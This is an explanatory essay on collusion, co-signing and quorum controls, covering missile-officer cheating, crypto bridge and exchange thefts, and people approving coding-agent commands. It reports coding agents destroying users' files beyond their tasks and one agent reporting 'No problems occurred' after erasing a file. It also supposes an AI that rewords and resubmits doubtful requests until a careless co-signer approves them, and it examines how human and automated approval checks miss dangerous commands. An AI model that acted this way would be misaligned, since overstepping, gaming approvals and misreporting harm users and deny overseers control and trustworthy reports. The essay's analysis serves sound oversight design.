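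Investigators discovered the cheating at Malmstrom by accident, when they found test material on phones they were examining in a drug inquiry that included three launch officers. Garamone's *34 ICBM launch officers implicated in cheating probe* reports that one officer appeared at first to have shared answers with 16 others. When officials then questioned all the launch officers at the base, 17 more admitted at least knowing about the cheating, and none of them had reported it.

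The number of officers under investigation eventually reached 100. An Air Force team reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. These involved officers who had sent, received or asked for answers, and some who had only known about the sharing and said nothing. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that if one person had spoken up, "this could have been very different."

If each of the 79 had decided independently, with only a 5 per cent chance of reporting the cheating during those two years, the probability that at least one would have reported it is about 98 per cent. Their reluctance must have had common causes. Some had cheated themselves and would have had to confess, and others presumably took their colleagues' silence as a sign that the matter wasn't serious.

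The Air Force attributed the cheating to pressure to be perfect. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but officers felt they had to score 100 because commanders sometimes used the scores alone to decide whom to promote. Wilson said that none of them had needed the answers to pass. That is believable, since 97 of the first 100 officers retested across the missile force passed, in line with earlier results, although those 100 may not have included the officers suspended for cheating.

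Wilson also said that the cheating would probably not have happened without the central group of four, three of whom were under investigation for drugs. Reporters found this hard to reconcile with a problem in the whole culture. Both explanations could be right, since the four could have supplied the answers while the pressure made other officers want them. The Air Force found no cheating at its other two missile bases, but it had asked people there without searching their phones. This is weak reassurance, because officers at Malmstrom had admitted nothing until investigators found the messages.

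An officer who knew about the cheating but had not used the answers gained little by staying silent, so the collusion condition does not explain his behaviour well. He did avoid the consequences of speaking up. Wilson said officers believed any error could end their careers, which would make reporting a friend seem drastic.

Harsher penalties can therefore make collusion more profitable. The condition G > q(L1 + L2) assumes that the chance of discovery doesn't depend on the size of the losses, but when discovery depends on colleagues, larger losses may make it less likely. In the earlier example, a theft of $100,000 did not pay when each person stood to lose $300,000 and q was 0.2. Suppose the employer doubles the penalty to $600,000 each, and colleagues become so reluctant to report that q falls to 0.08. The combined expected loss drops from $120,000 to $96,000, which is less than the $100,000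 gained from the theft.

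## Do job rotation, random pairing and compulsory leave prevent collusion?

The fraud at Punjab National Bank came to light when new staff took over. Some organisations deliberately create chances for such discoveries. Job rotation periodically moves people to new posts, so that two people who might trade favours don't work together for long. Random pairing assigns the co-signer only after the initiator submits a request, so the initiator doesn't know in advance whom to bribe. Compulsory leave sends someone away while a colleague does their work and may find what they were hiding.

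Compulsory leave makes collusion less profitable by raising the chance of discovery. Rotation and random pairing mainly make it harder for colluders to trust each other. That trust matters because no court will enforce a bribe, so each side needs some other reason to keep its promise.

### Favours between strangers

Customs services regularly rotate officers between offices, according to U4, an anti-corruption research centre. In 1998 the German federal government ordered regular rotation in posts exposed to corruption, although there was no clear evidence that it worked. Abbink tested the idea in an experiment at the University of Bonn, reported in *Staff Rotation* (1999; journal version 2004).

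The game was much like the one Schikora later used in Munich. A player acting as a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the experiment's currency, to offer an official a bribe of up to 9 talers, which the experimenter tripled. If the official accepted, both players had a 0.3 per cent chance of being disqualified and losing all their earnings. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 talers, and a favour to the firm. The favour gave the firm 56 talers and the official 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other players.

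Suppose the firm offers 6 talers, so the official receives 18. The favour costs her 6, which leaves her 12 ahead, but if she takes the bribe and decides honestly she is 18 ahead. A selfish official who will never meet the firm again should therefore cheat it, and a firm that expects this should offer nothing. If the firm will keep paying as long as she keeps delivering, the favour may be worth more. Let p be the chance, after each deal, that the two will do another. Ignoring the small risk of disqualification, delivering pays if

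12/(1 − p) > 18

which is true whenever p is above one in three.

In an earlier experiment, 18 pairs played this game for 30 rounds without changing partners. Abbink gave 54 new participants a randomly chosen, anonymous partner in every round. The average offer fell from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of rounds in which the official did the favour fell from 43.3 per cent to 14.3 per cent. Officials who received an offer were also less likely to do the favour. The effect was large, but some people still traded favours with strangers who could not repay them later.

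Abbink's design is closer to random pairing than to job rotation as organisations practise it. If a customs officer sees the same importer every week and moves to another port after about three years, the chance that any one deal will be followed by another is about 99 per cent, far above the one in three at which honouring a bribe becomes profitable. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well slow rotation works.

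Two later experiments support part of the result. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour, and more likely to keep the bribe and do nothing, when their partners were strangers. German players acting as firms apparently expected this, since they bribed less often and offered less. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to return the favour when they took a bribe. Firms have less need of a long relationship with such officials, and rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes. But officials accepted fewer bribes, and bribery distorted fewer decisions. Rotation may therefore reduce corruption in ways other than destroying trust, which matters because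 real accomplices can enforce a bargain without trust, for instance by threatening exposure.

The experiments involve a briber and an official, so applying them to two co-signers is an inference. It is a reasonable one if the co-signers take turns covering for each other, because each then relies on the other to return the favour.

### Two weeks away

Many frauds need daily attention. A clerk who pockets one customer's $5,000 loan repayment may cover the gap with the next customer's money, then cover that gap with a third customer's. If someone else does her job for a fortnight, nobody covers the latest gap and a customer complains about a missing payment.

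In its *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), the Federal Reserve tells banks to keep people in sensitive jobs, such as trading and wire transfer, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The absence has to be long enough for all pending transactions to clear. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance after several large trading losses caused by illegal activity, and last revised it in October 2025.

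The Federal Reserve considers it most important that another employee process the absent person's daily work during compulsory leave, since nobody will discover wrongdoing if the work piles up. A bank must also cut off the absent person's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out that person's instructions. Managers may grant exceptions, but they must document them and tell the internal auditors.

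The case of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, shows what such a rule is for. By January 2008 he had secretly bet €49 billion on share indices, and the bank lost €4.9 billion. The bank's internal investigation report, *Mission Green* (2008), explains that he hid his bets behind fictitious trades that appeared to offset them. He often set their start dates well in the future, because the bank would not seek confirmation until a few days before a trade began. He cancelled each one in time and entered another. Investigators found 947 fictitious trades that he had entered and then cancelled.

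Kerviel took only four days of holiday in 2007, according to Finextra's *Government report alleges risk and security failures at SocGen*. A senior manager formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take leave four times but accepted his explanations, which referred to his father's death, and the bank took no further action.

Two weeks of compulsory leave would probably have exposed Jérôme Kerviel's fictitious trades at Société Générale, because someone else would have had to explain them to the control departments. Staff there often asked about anomalies, and he always had an answer ready. On 15 January 2008, one of them emailed him about eight fictitious trades at 17:47 and had a reply by 17:57. He could still have avoided exposure by dating the fictitious trades to outlast his holiday.

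That person might have been his trading assistant, who worked in a separate division and was supposed to be the first check on him. The assistant had entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades. Société Générale saw signs of collusion but could not question the assistant during the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts. If he was an accomplice, he could have kept the fraud hidden while the trader was away for two weeks. Compulsory leave is therefore much better at exposing a lone fraudster than a pair, unless both take leave at the same time or the stand-in comes from another team.

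Operators could impose the equivalent of compulsory leave on an AI system by suspending its access and giving its work to people, or to an unrelated system, until all its pending actions had finished. They would have to keep the suspended system from passing instructions to its replacement, just as a bank has to stop a trader on leave from phoning his assistant.

### Losses with and without these measures

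The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Where the victim organization had job rotation or mandatory vacation, the median loss was $65,000 and the median fraud lasted 8 months, compared with $128,000 and 12 months where it had neither. The association counts the two measures as one control, so these figures don't show which matters more.

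The figures also do not show that either measure caused the difference. All 18 controls in the survey were associated with lower losses, as one would expect if well-run organisations tend to have many controls at once. Even employee support programmes were associated with a 36 per cent lower median loss, and counselling employees seems unlikely to prevent that much theft. Organisation size seems to explain little of the difference. Only 8 per cent of victims with fewer than 100 employees used rotation or mandatory vacation, compared with 32 per cent of larger ones, but median losses ranged only from $100,000 to $126,000 across the size groups.

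The sample also leaves out organisations that had no fraud or never found it. If compulsory leave exposes small thefts that would otherwise be missed, it will lower the median loss among known cases even if it prevents no thefts. Twenty-seven per cent of the victims had the control, but this would suggest prevention only if the share were higher among organisations in general, which the survey did not measure.

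ACFE lists refusal to take vacations as a warning sign of fraud. Cases with this sign had a median loss of $250,000, compared with $104,000 for all cases. This fits the theory that someone running a large fraud has to stay at work to keep it going. Refusing vacations would still be a poor basis for accusing anyone, since many honest people skip them too.

### The cost of working with strangers

Breaking up pairs also separates people who work well together. In the NTSB's 1994 study of airline accidents involving crew error, the captain and first officer were on their first flight together in 7 of the 16 accidents with data (44 per cent), and on their first day together in 11 of 15 (73 per cent).

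For comparison, the Board asked four airlines how long they kept crews together in a typical month. It estimated that between 2.8 and 10.5 per cent of ordinary flights were a crew's first together. Data from two of the airlines also gave estimates for the share of days that were a crew's first together, which were 6.8 and 30.3 per cent. Even at the highest rate for flights, 7 or more of 16 accident flights would be a crew's first by chance only about once in 1,500 times. If taken at face value, the figures imply that a crew's first flight was more than six times as likely to end in such an accident as a later one.

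The true ratio could be much smaller. The airlines' figures came from 1993, while the accidents happened between 1978 and 1990, and the study had no data on familiarity for most of its 37 accidents. Newly paired crews may also differ in other ways, such as including more pilots called in at short notice. A 1986 NASA experiment is better evidence of cause because it put crews through the same simulated flight. Crews that had recently flown together made fewer serious errors than those that had not.

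*Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, by Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, examined 50 accidents between 1991 and 2010 and also associated crews less familiar with each other with higher accident rates. One of its three measures was whether the accident happened on the first flight of the day. This is an odd test of familiarity because the pilots might have spent the previous day together.

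Random pairing should cause fewer problems in an approval queue than in a cockpit, as long as every co-signer knows the work. Pilots have to coordinate from minute to minute, but a co-signer can judge a payment without having met the person who entered it. Rotation is riskier, because it can put someone in a job they don't understand.

A change of manager weakened supervision of Kerviel at Société Générale. His first manager had caught him holding an unauthorised position of about €10 million in 2005 and reprimanded him. That manager resigned in January 2007, and the bank did not replace him until April. By late March, Kerviel had built up a position of €5.5 billion. The new manager had no specific knowledge of trading and did not examine his traders' positions in detail.

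Kerviel also varied his fictitious trades so that he seldom dealt with the same people in the control departments. Random pairing could give a dishonest initiator this advantage without any effort, because each co-signer would see only a few of the requests and might miss a pattern that a regular checker would recognise. Showing every co-signer the initiator's earlier requests, including the rejected ones, would restore much of what a regular checker would know.

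### When the pool is too small

Random pairing makes the co-signer hard to predict only if there are enough people to choose from. Suppose an initiator has one accomplice among 20 eligible co-signers. A forbidden request has a 5 per cent chance of reaching the accomplice, and otherwise goes to someone honest. With three eligible co-signers, the chance of reaching the accomplice rises to one in three.

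Random pairing gives less protection if the initiator can withdraw and resubmit a request. Five attempts would reach the accomplice at least once 23 per cent of the time in the pool of 20, and 87 per cent in the pool of three. The software should therefore send a resubmitted request back to the person who first drew it. Even without bribery, an AI system that gets better at winning approval could learn to send doubtful requests when the least careful co-signer is on duty, or to reword and resubmit them until that person draws one.

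Abbink's participants were matched within groups of three firms and three officials, so they met the same partner about one round in three. He told them only that the pairs changed at random, so they didn't know the pool was that small. In an office with three co-signers, everyone knows who the other two are and can work out who approved what. They can then return favours almost as easily as fixed partners can, so random pairing would probably reduce bribery less than it did in Abbink's Bonn experiment.

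The pool of available co-signers is also smaller than the full staff list. An organisation with 12 qualified co-signers working three shifts has four available at a time. If one is on holiday and another reports to the person making the request, only two are left, so any request that needs two co-signers will go to the same pair.

Borrowing people from other teams would help, but they would need training in work they seldom do. Abbink notes that staff who rotate need broader skills and may therefore cost more to employ. If two people must sign and two of the eligible people are colluding, the chance that both are drawn for a particular request is 1 in 6 with a pool of four and 1 in 190 with a pool of 20. Getting below 1 in 100 takes 15 eligible people on every shift. Compulsory leave needs only one competent outsider for two weeks, so a team can use it even if it is too small for random pairing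 to make the signers hard to predict.

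## Does a quorum of keys guarantee a quorum of people?

An organisation with enough co-signers still has to block any action until the required number of them, the quorum, agree. Cryptography can enforce this by tying each approval to a secret key. In a 3-of-5 system, five people hold keys and any three can act. Cryptocurrency companies rely on such systems because payments on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, are usually impossible to reverse. The record also lets outsiders trace thefts in unusual detail.

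### Splitting a key and sharing a wallet

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method of split knowledge that works for any quorum of t people out of n. When t is two, the method uses a straight line, because two points determine a line but many lines pass through any single point.

Suppose the secret is 7, and all the arithmetic is done on a clock numbered 0 to 10. Someone picks a random step, say 3, and keeps adding it to the secret. The first person's share is 7 + 3 = 10. The second person's is 13, which is 2 on this clock, and the third person's is 5. If the first two people compare shares, they can see that the step is 3 and subtract it from 10 to get the secret, 7. The first person alone can't tell whether the secret is 4 with a step of 6, or 9 with a step of 1. For each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one step would produce the share that person holds, so a single share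 rules out none of them.

A 3-of-5 split uses a curve with a squared term, which takes three points to determine. Real systems also use arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, with too many possible values for anyone to try them all.

With Shamir's method, someone has to reassemble the secret to use it, and whoever controls the computer where that happens then has the whole key. Threshold signatures avoid this. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a key can calculate for a given message, but anyone can check it. In a threshold scheme, each person does part of the calculation with their own share, and software combines the parts into one signature.

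In the example, the secret key is twice the first share minus the second, since 20 − 2 = 18, or 7 on the clock. Suppose signing a message meant multiplying the key by 4. Someone with the whole key would get 28, which is 6 on the clock. The two people can produce the same signature without rebuilding the key. The first calculates 2 × 10 × 4 = 80, which is 3 on the clock, and the second calculates −2 × 4 = −8, which is also 3. Adding these parts gives 6. Real schemes use harder arithmetic and add random numbers so that nobody can work out the shares from the parts.

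A multisig wallet is simpler. Each person has their own complete key, and a program on the blockchain lists the accepted keys and releases money only when enough of them have signed.

Outsiders can check much more about a multisig wallet than about a threshold signature. They can normally look up the wallet's accepted keys, its quorum, and which keys approved each payment. A threshold signature usually looks like an ordinary signature from a single key, so a 15-of-20 system may be indistinguishable from one person signing alone. Neither system shows who holds the keys, so outsiders can't tell whether five keys in a multisig wallet belong to five people or to one person with five devices.

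### What a quorum is worth

Let p be the chance that a thief obtains any particular key, and suppose that losing one key makes losing another no more likely. The chance that the thief gets at least t of the n keys is

Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), added up for every k from t to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n. With a 3-of-5 quorum and a 5 per cent chance of losing each key, the thief gets exactly three keys 0.113 per cent of the time and four or five keys 0.003 per cent of the time. The total is about 0.12 per cent.

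The same formula gives the chance that honest signers can't act, which happens when at least n − t + 1 of them are unavailable. For this risk, n − t + 1 replaces t, and p becomes the chance that any one signer is unavailable. The table shows both risks for five keys, with p at 5 per cent in each case.

| Quorum | Chance that a thief can act | Chance that honest signers can't act |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
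| 2-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

Suppose one office keeps three of the five keys in one safe. A thief who opens the safe has a quorum, so the risk of theft is 5 per cent, about 43 times as high as before. The other two keys don't affect the risk, because two keys are too few for a quorum and a thief who has opened the safe doesn't need them. If the office kept only two of the five keys in the safe, the risk would be about 0.7 per cent.

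The effective quorum is the smallest number of independent parties who between them control enough keys or votes to act. It is three when five separate people hold the keys, two when one office holds two of them, and one when an office holds three. (A later section applies this measure to approvals of AI-initiated actions.)

### Three bridges with too few keyholders

Some of the largest early cryptocurrency thefts were from bridges, services that hold coins on one blockchain while people use equivalent coins on another. The Ronin bridge served players of Sky Mavis's online game Axie Infinity. Nine computers called validators each held a key, and a withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. In March 2022, thieves took 173,600 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and 25.5 million dollar-linked coins.

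Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the thieves tricked a Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems and reached all four. They got the fifth signature from a validator run by Axie DAO, a separate organisation. In November 2021 Axie DAO had let Sky Mavis sign transactions on its behalf to cope with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

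Revoking the permission would have raised the effective quorum from one to two, since Sky Mavis would then have needed one other validator. Nobody could have seen this from the list of nine keys, because the permission was in the companies' own systems and not on the blockchain.

Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Sky Mavis had chosen a low quorum partly because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network. After the theft, Ronin raised the quorum to eight of nine. If each validator were unavailable 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, withdrawals would stall 23 per cent of the time under the new rule and less than 0.1 per cent under the old one. But the effective quorum also rose to five, provided that the five validators outside Sky Mavis had separate owners and the old permission was gone.

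Ronin blamed the theft on its small number of validators and planned to have 21 within months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if other people run them, because a company that controlled all of them could reach a quorum by itself.

Harmony's Horizon bridge required two of its five keys, and in June 2022 thieves obtained two and took about $100 million. If keys are independent, a 2-of-5 quorum is about 20 times as easy to defeat as a 3-of-5 quorum. Harmony said it had stored the keys itself, in encrypted form, so the bridge may not have had even two independent parties. After the theft, Harmony raised the quorum to four of five. That would protect much better against a thief who steals keys one at a time than against one who gets into the place where Harmony keeps them all.

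Multichain, another bridge, split its keys into shares held on several servers. After it lost more than $100 million in July 2023, its team said that all the servers ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account, and that Chinese police had detained him in May. If this is true, one person's account was enough to meet the quorum. His detention also left his colleagues unable to run the servers, so the system failed on availability as well as security. It is unclear whether an insider or an intruder moved the money.

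### Separate shares with a common weakness

Keys can have separate owners and still be vulnerable to the same attack. Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, lost about $12.6 million on 21 November 2026. Onchain Diary's *Chainflip*, which summarises the company's report, says the attacker registered as a new validator with the minimum deposit. The other validators never voted the newcomer in, but their computers accepted its connections, as they had to for any candidate. Chainflip says the attacker then used a flaw in a shared networking library to run code on validators' machines and copy their key shares, though it has not confirmed every step.

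With enough shares, the attacker could sign withdrawals without the validators taking part. The signatures were valid, so the vault had no basis for rejecting them.

Adding validators does little about such a flaw. If there is a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that exposes every machine at once, the risk of theft in the 3-of-5 example rises from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, and a larger quorum cannot bring it below 1 per cent. Having validators run different software should help more, though several versions cost more to write and maintain than one.

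The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows that a thief may not need any key shares. On 29 October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026) calls it the largest theft of any kind on record. The main Ethereum wallet involved used multi-party computation, the broader technique behind threshold signatures, in which several computers calculate a result together without revealing their shares to each other. But the attackers had gained control of a system that could request signatures, and Binance's signing service signed what they asked for.

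The money was in "hot" wallets, which pay customers' withdrawals automatically. Donnelly explains that no human has to approve these payments, because customers want their money quickly. The shares therefore protected the key, but no quorum of people judged how Binance's systems used it. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), Binance says internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the engineers' computers.

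Emptying the Ethereum wallet one currency at a time would have taken 64 signatures. Instead, the attackers had it sign an instruction that let a program they controlled take over the wallet. The instruction had to include the wallet's next transaction number, which changed every few seconds as customers withdrew money, so the attackers submitted 50 copies with different numbers. One matched, and a single transaction then removed about $2.53 billion.

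Multi-party computation also slowed the response. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* reports that no single key could revoke the attackers' control, so Binance had to improvise a procedure. It regained control about four hours after the first transfers. Cancelling a dangerous permission should need fewer approvals than granting one, much as any monitoring missile crew can cancel a launch it could not order alone.

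### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on 21 February 2025, although separate people with separate keys approved the transaction. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* describes the wallet as a 3-of-6 multisig, meaning that any three of its six keys could approve a transaction. The three signers thought they were approving a routine transfer from a "cold" wallet, kept offline for safety, to one the company used more often.

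Bybit prepared such transfers on a website called Safe{Wallet}. The Safe{Wallet} team found that attackers had compromised one of its developers' computers and used it to propose a disguised transaction (Safe Ecosystem Foundation, 2025). The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* says the attackers altered the website's code to affect only Bybit's wallets. The page showed the signers the expected transfer, but their hardware devices received a different transaction to sign.

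Trail of Bits' *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025) explains that the attackers changed the destination address in the real transaction and switched its operation type from 0 to 1. Type 0 calls another program normally, while type 1 runs that program with the wallet's own powers. The attackers' program replaced the code that controlled the wallet, so they could withdraw the money without further signatures.

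The last signer was Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou. He had checked the website's address and the destination on the screen. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, he said he did not verify the transaction data on his hardware device before signing. The device was separate from the false page, but Trail of Bits thinks most users would have found it nearly impossible to spot the change among strings of letters and digits with no readable explanation. A more careful signer with the same device might well have approved the transaction too.

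*Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* (Sikder, 2025) reports that the security firm Sygnia found the malicious code by examining data stored in web browsers. All three signers' computers had received the same altered code. If the signers were independent, the effective quorum was still three, but the thieves needed only one source of false information to deceive them all. At Bangladesh Bank, by contrast, no second person saw the fraudulent orders.

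A single suspicious signer might not have saved the money. A 3-of-6 wallet needs only three approvals, so four signers have to refuse to block a transaction. A signer with doubts therefore has to warn the others as well as withhold a signature.

### Approvals that waited at Drift

On 1 April 2026, thieves took about $280 million from Drift, a trading service on the Solana blockchain, though later reports put the loss as high as $295 million. To do so, they took over the powers of Drift's Security Council, according to a company statement quoted in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* (2026) reports that the security firm Mandiant blamed a North Korean group. The US government had also attributed the Ronin and Bybit thefts to North Korean hackers.

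BlockEden.xyz's *Drift Protocol's $285M Exploit Used a Legitimate Solana Feature* says that using the council's powers required two of five signatures. The research firm Four Pillars reports that the attackers misrepresented transactions to get legitimate signers to approve them in advance. Nobody stole the signers' keys or broke Drift's code.

A signed Solana transaction normally expires within a couple of minutes. The attackers used "durable nonces", which keep a signature valid until someone uses or cancels it. These have a legitimate use for people who keep their keys offline and need time to carry a transaction to and from a disconnected machine. They also let the attackers collect approvals at different times and use them together. The takeover took less than a minute once the attackers submitted the transactions.

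The council's effective quorum was presumably two, as intended. That is low when a fraudster can approach all five members and needs to fool only two. If each member had an independent 10 per cent chance of being deceived, the fraudster would succeed 8 per cent of the time against a 2-of-5 quorum and about 0.05 per cent against 4-of-5. But one convincing story might fool several people at once, so the benefit of a higher quorum is probably smaller.

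### Showing who holds the keys and what they sign

If a service disclosed who controlled each key, customers could work out its effective quorum. A truthful list would have shown that Sky Mavis held four of Ronin's nine keys. It would probably have left out the leftover permission from Axie DAO, which Sky Mavis seems to have forgotten. An outside auditor would therefore need to check computer access as well as ownership. No good evidence yet shows whether disclosure reduces thefts.

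Disclosure can also help attackers. According to Binance, an engineer on its wallet team installed tampered software in June 2026. The company replaced his computer, but Onchain Diary notes that the attackers had by then learned who else worked on the team. In September a fake recruiter approached another engineer and got him to open a malicious coding assignment on his work computer. Publishing which organisations hold keys and giving individual names only to an auditor would be safer.

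Independent displays address the failure at Bybit more directly. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommends that signers compute a transaction's hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it, character by character, with the one on the hardware device. A hash is a short code that changes if any detail of the transaction changes. At Bybit, the hash of a routine transfer would not have matched the one on the device. But the second computer has to start from the transfer the company intended, because if it fetched the altered transaction, the hashes would match.

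Comparing long codes is tedious, and signers might soon stop doing it carefully. A device would be easier to use if it showed in plain words that the transaction would replace the wallet's controlling code. EIP-7730 is a standard for such displays.

The argument for these displays is based on how the attack worked, not on trials with signers. Trail of Bits acknowledges that it inferred some of Bybit's practices from outside. It also sells security reviews, and Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* describes other firms trying to profit from the theft. But Trail of Bits points to similar breaches at WazirX, which lost $230 million, and Radiant Capital, which lost $50 million, so the weakness was not unique to Bybit. A better display would not have helped at Binance or Chainflip, where nobody looked at the transactions before they went through.

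### Delays and limits

A mandatory delay between approval and payment gives people time to cancel. The Wilson Center argues that delaying large withdrawals would have let Bybit review the transaction and freeze the funds. Drift's council had no delay, and even an hour might have given someone time to object.

A delay works only if someone examines the waiting transaction. Zhou said that he received an emergency call about 30 minutes after signing, but by then the money was leaving. If a delay had held the transaction back, there would have been no missing money to alert anyone. Sky Mavis noticed the Ronin theft after six days, only because a customer could not withdraw 5,000 ether. A one-day delay would not have helped unless the company had also started watching for large withdrawals.

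Chainflip's monitor posted a warning eight minutes after the first bitcoin left. The company was still testing the monitor and had seen false alarms, so nobody raised the alarm for another 52 minutes. The attacker emptied the Ethereum vault during that time. Even after the company had replaced the keys and paused the service, the attacker used the old key to take another 10 bitcoin.

Automatic expiry is a related safeguard, because a thief can't hoard approvals that soon become invalid. *Solana weighs durable nonce removal after Drift exploit* (Brooks, 2026) reports that Solana's developers have proposed removing durable nonces and plan to deactivate them in 2027. Removing them would block the method used against Drift, but exchanges and custodians would have to change how they sign offline. The change would not stop an attacker who could get two people to sign within the same few minutes.

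Spending limits reduce the loss when everything else fails. The Ronin thieves needed only two transactions, and the company promised that its rebuilt bridge would not release such large sums without human involvement. In August 2024, a faulty update let an outsider withdraw money from the bridge without proper approval. He got about $12 million, the most that the new limits allowed in one transaction, and returned it. The limit worked as intended, but this is a single case, and a hostile attacker might have kept trying.

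A payment limit is useless if the attacker can remove it. At Bybit, Drift and Binance, the attackers gained control of a wallet or its administrators' powers before taking most or all of the money, so a limit on ordinary payments might not have applied to them. Trail of Bits recommends disabling the type of operation used against Bybit, or making each signature valid only for a particular program. An organisation that needs to change a wallet's rules could require a higher quorum and a longer delay for that change than for any payment, because a single change can put all the money at risk.

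## What happens when people are asked to approve an AI agent's actions?

Software developers who use coding agents already approve AI-initiated actions, often many times a day. A coding agent is an AI system that programs by editing files and running commands on the developer's computer. Before it runs a command that could change something, it normally pauses and shows a permission prompt with the command and perhaps a short description. The developer then approves or refuses the command. Many products also let the developer approve it and not be asked again about commands of that kind.

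Permission prompts are often almost as hard to judge as the codes on the Bybit signers' devices. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks like a routine installation but runs whatever code is in setup.py. A developer has to read the file to know what she is approving.

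### How often people refuse

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published two figures for how often the agent's users approve these prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gives 93 per cent, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published later that year in August, gives 97 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that people aren't paying attention. If 97 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfect approver will approve 97 per cent of them. Anthropic points out that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code shows them before starting a task, so they are willing to refuse some things. But a developer may reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, and she is much less likely to have a preference about a single command.

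An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Habituation probably explains the difference. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared, so the testers who reached 50 prompts may have included more people who clicked quickly from the start.

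Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks each action and blocks the risky ones. It blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). It missed only six of the 143 that people refused, so requiring approval from both a person and the automated check would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, barely more than the check alone.

The testers worked in a test environment and risked none of their own files, so they may have been less careful than a developer at her own computer. They also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Neither effect seems likely to explain a miss rate of 86 per cent.

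There is more reason to doubt the comparison with the automated check, because Anthropic was justifying making auto mode the default, and obviously dangerous commands are the easiest for software to catch. In the earlier article, Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had tried to do more than an employee wanted, and it missed 17 per cent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated a vague remark as consent. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

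Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved each action by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

Both articles recommend that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. These are the changes a co-signing rule would cover, so Anthropic's results don't justify leaving that review to software. The results do suggest that showing someone a command and two buttons isn't enough to get a careful review.

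### Turning the prompts off

Many people turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated between February 2024 and March 2026, of coding agents destroying, overwriting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and instead deleted the user's home directory, because "~" is also shorthand for that directory. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent involved harm that was at least partly permanent.

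The researchers judged that weaknesses in human review had contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. A few reports had both problems. More reports involved mistakes by the AI model or failures in the software meant to restrain it, so poor review was seldom the only cause.

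These reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky it is to switch the prompts off. They are better evidence of whether an approver can rely on what the agent reports. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. A co-signer who relies on an agent's account of its earlier steps may therefore be misinformed.

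### Rules written in advance

People could also reduce the number of prompts they have to answer by deciding in advance which kinds of action to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each of them supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond those tasks.

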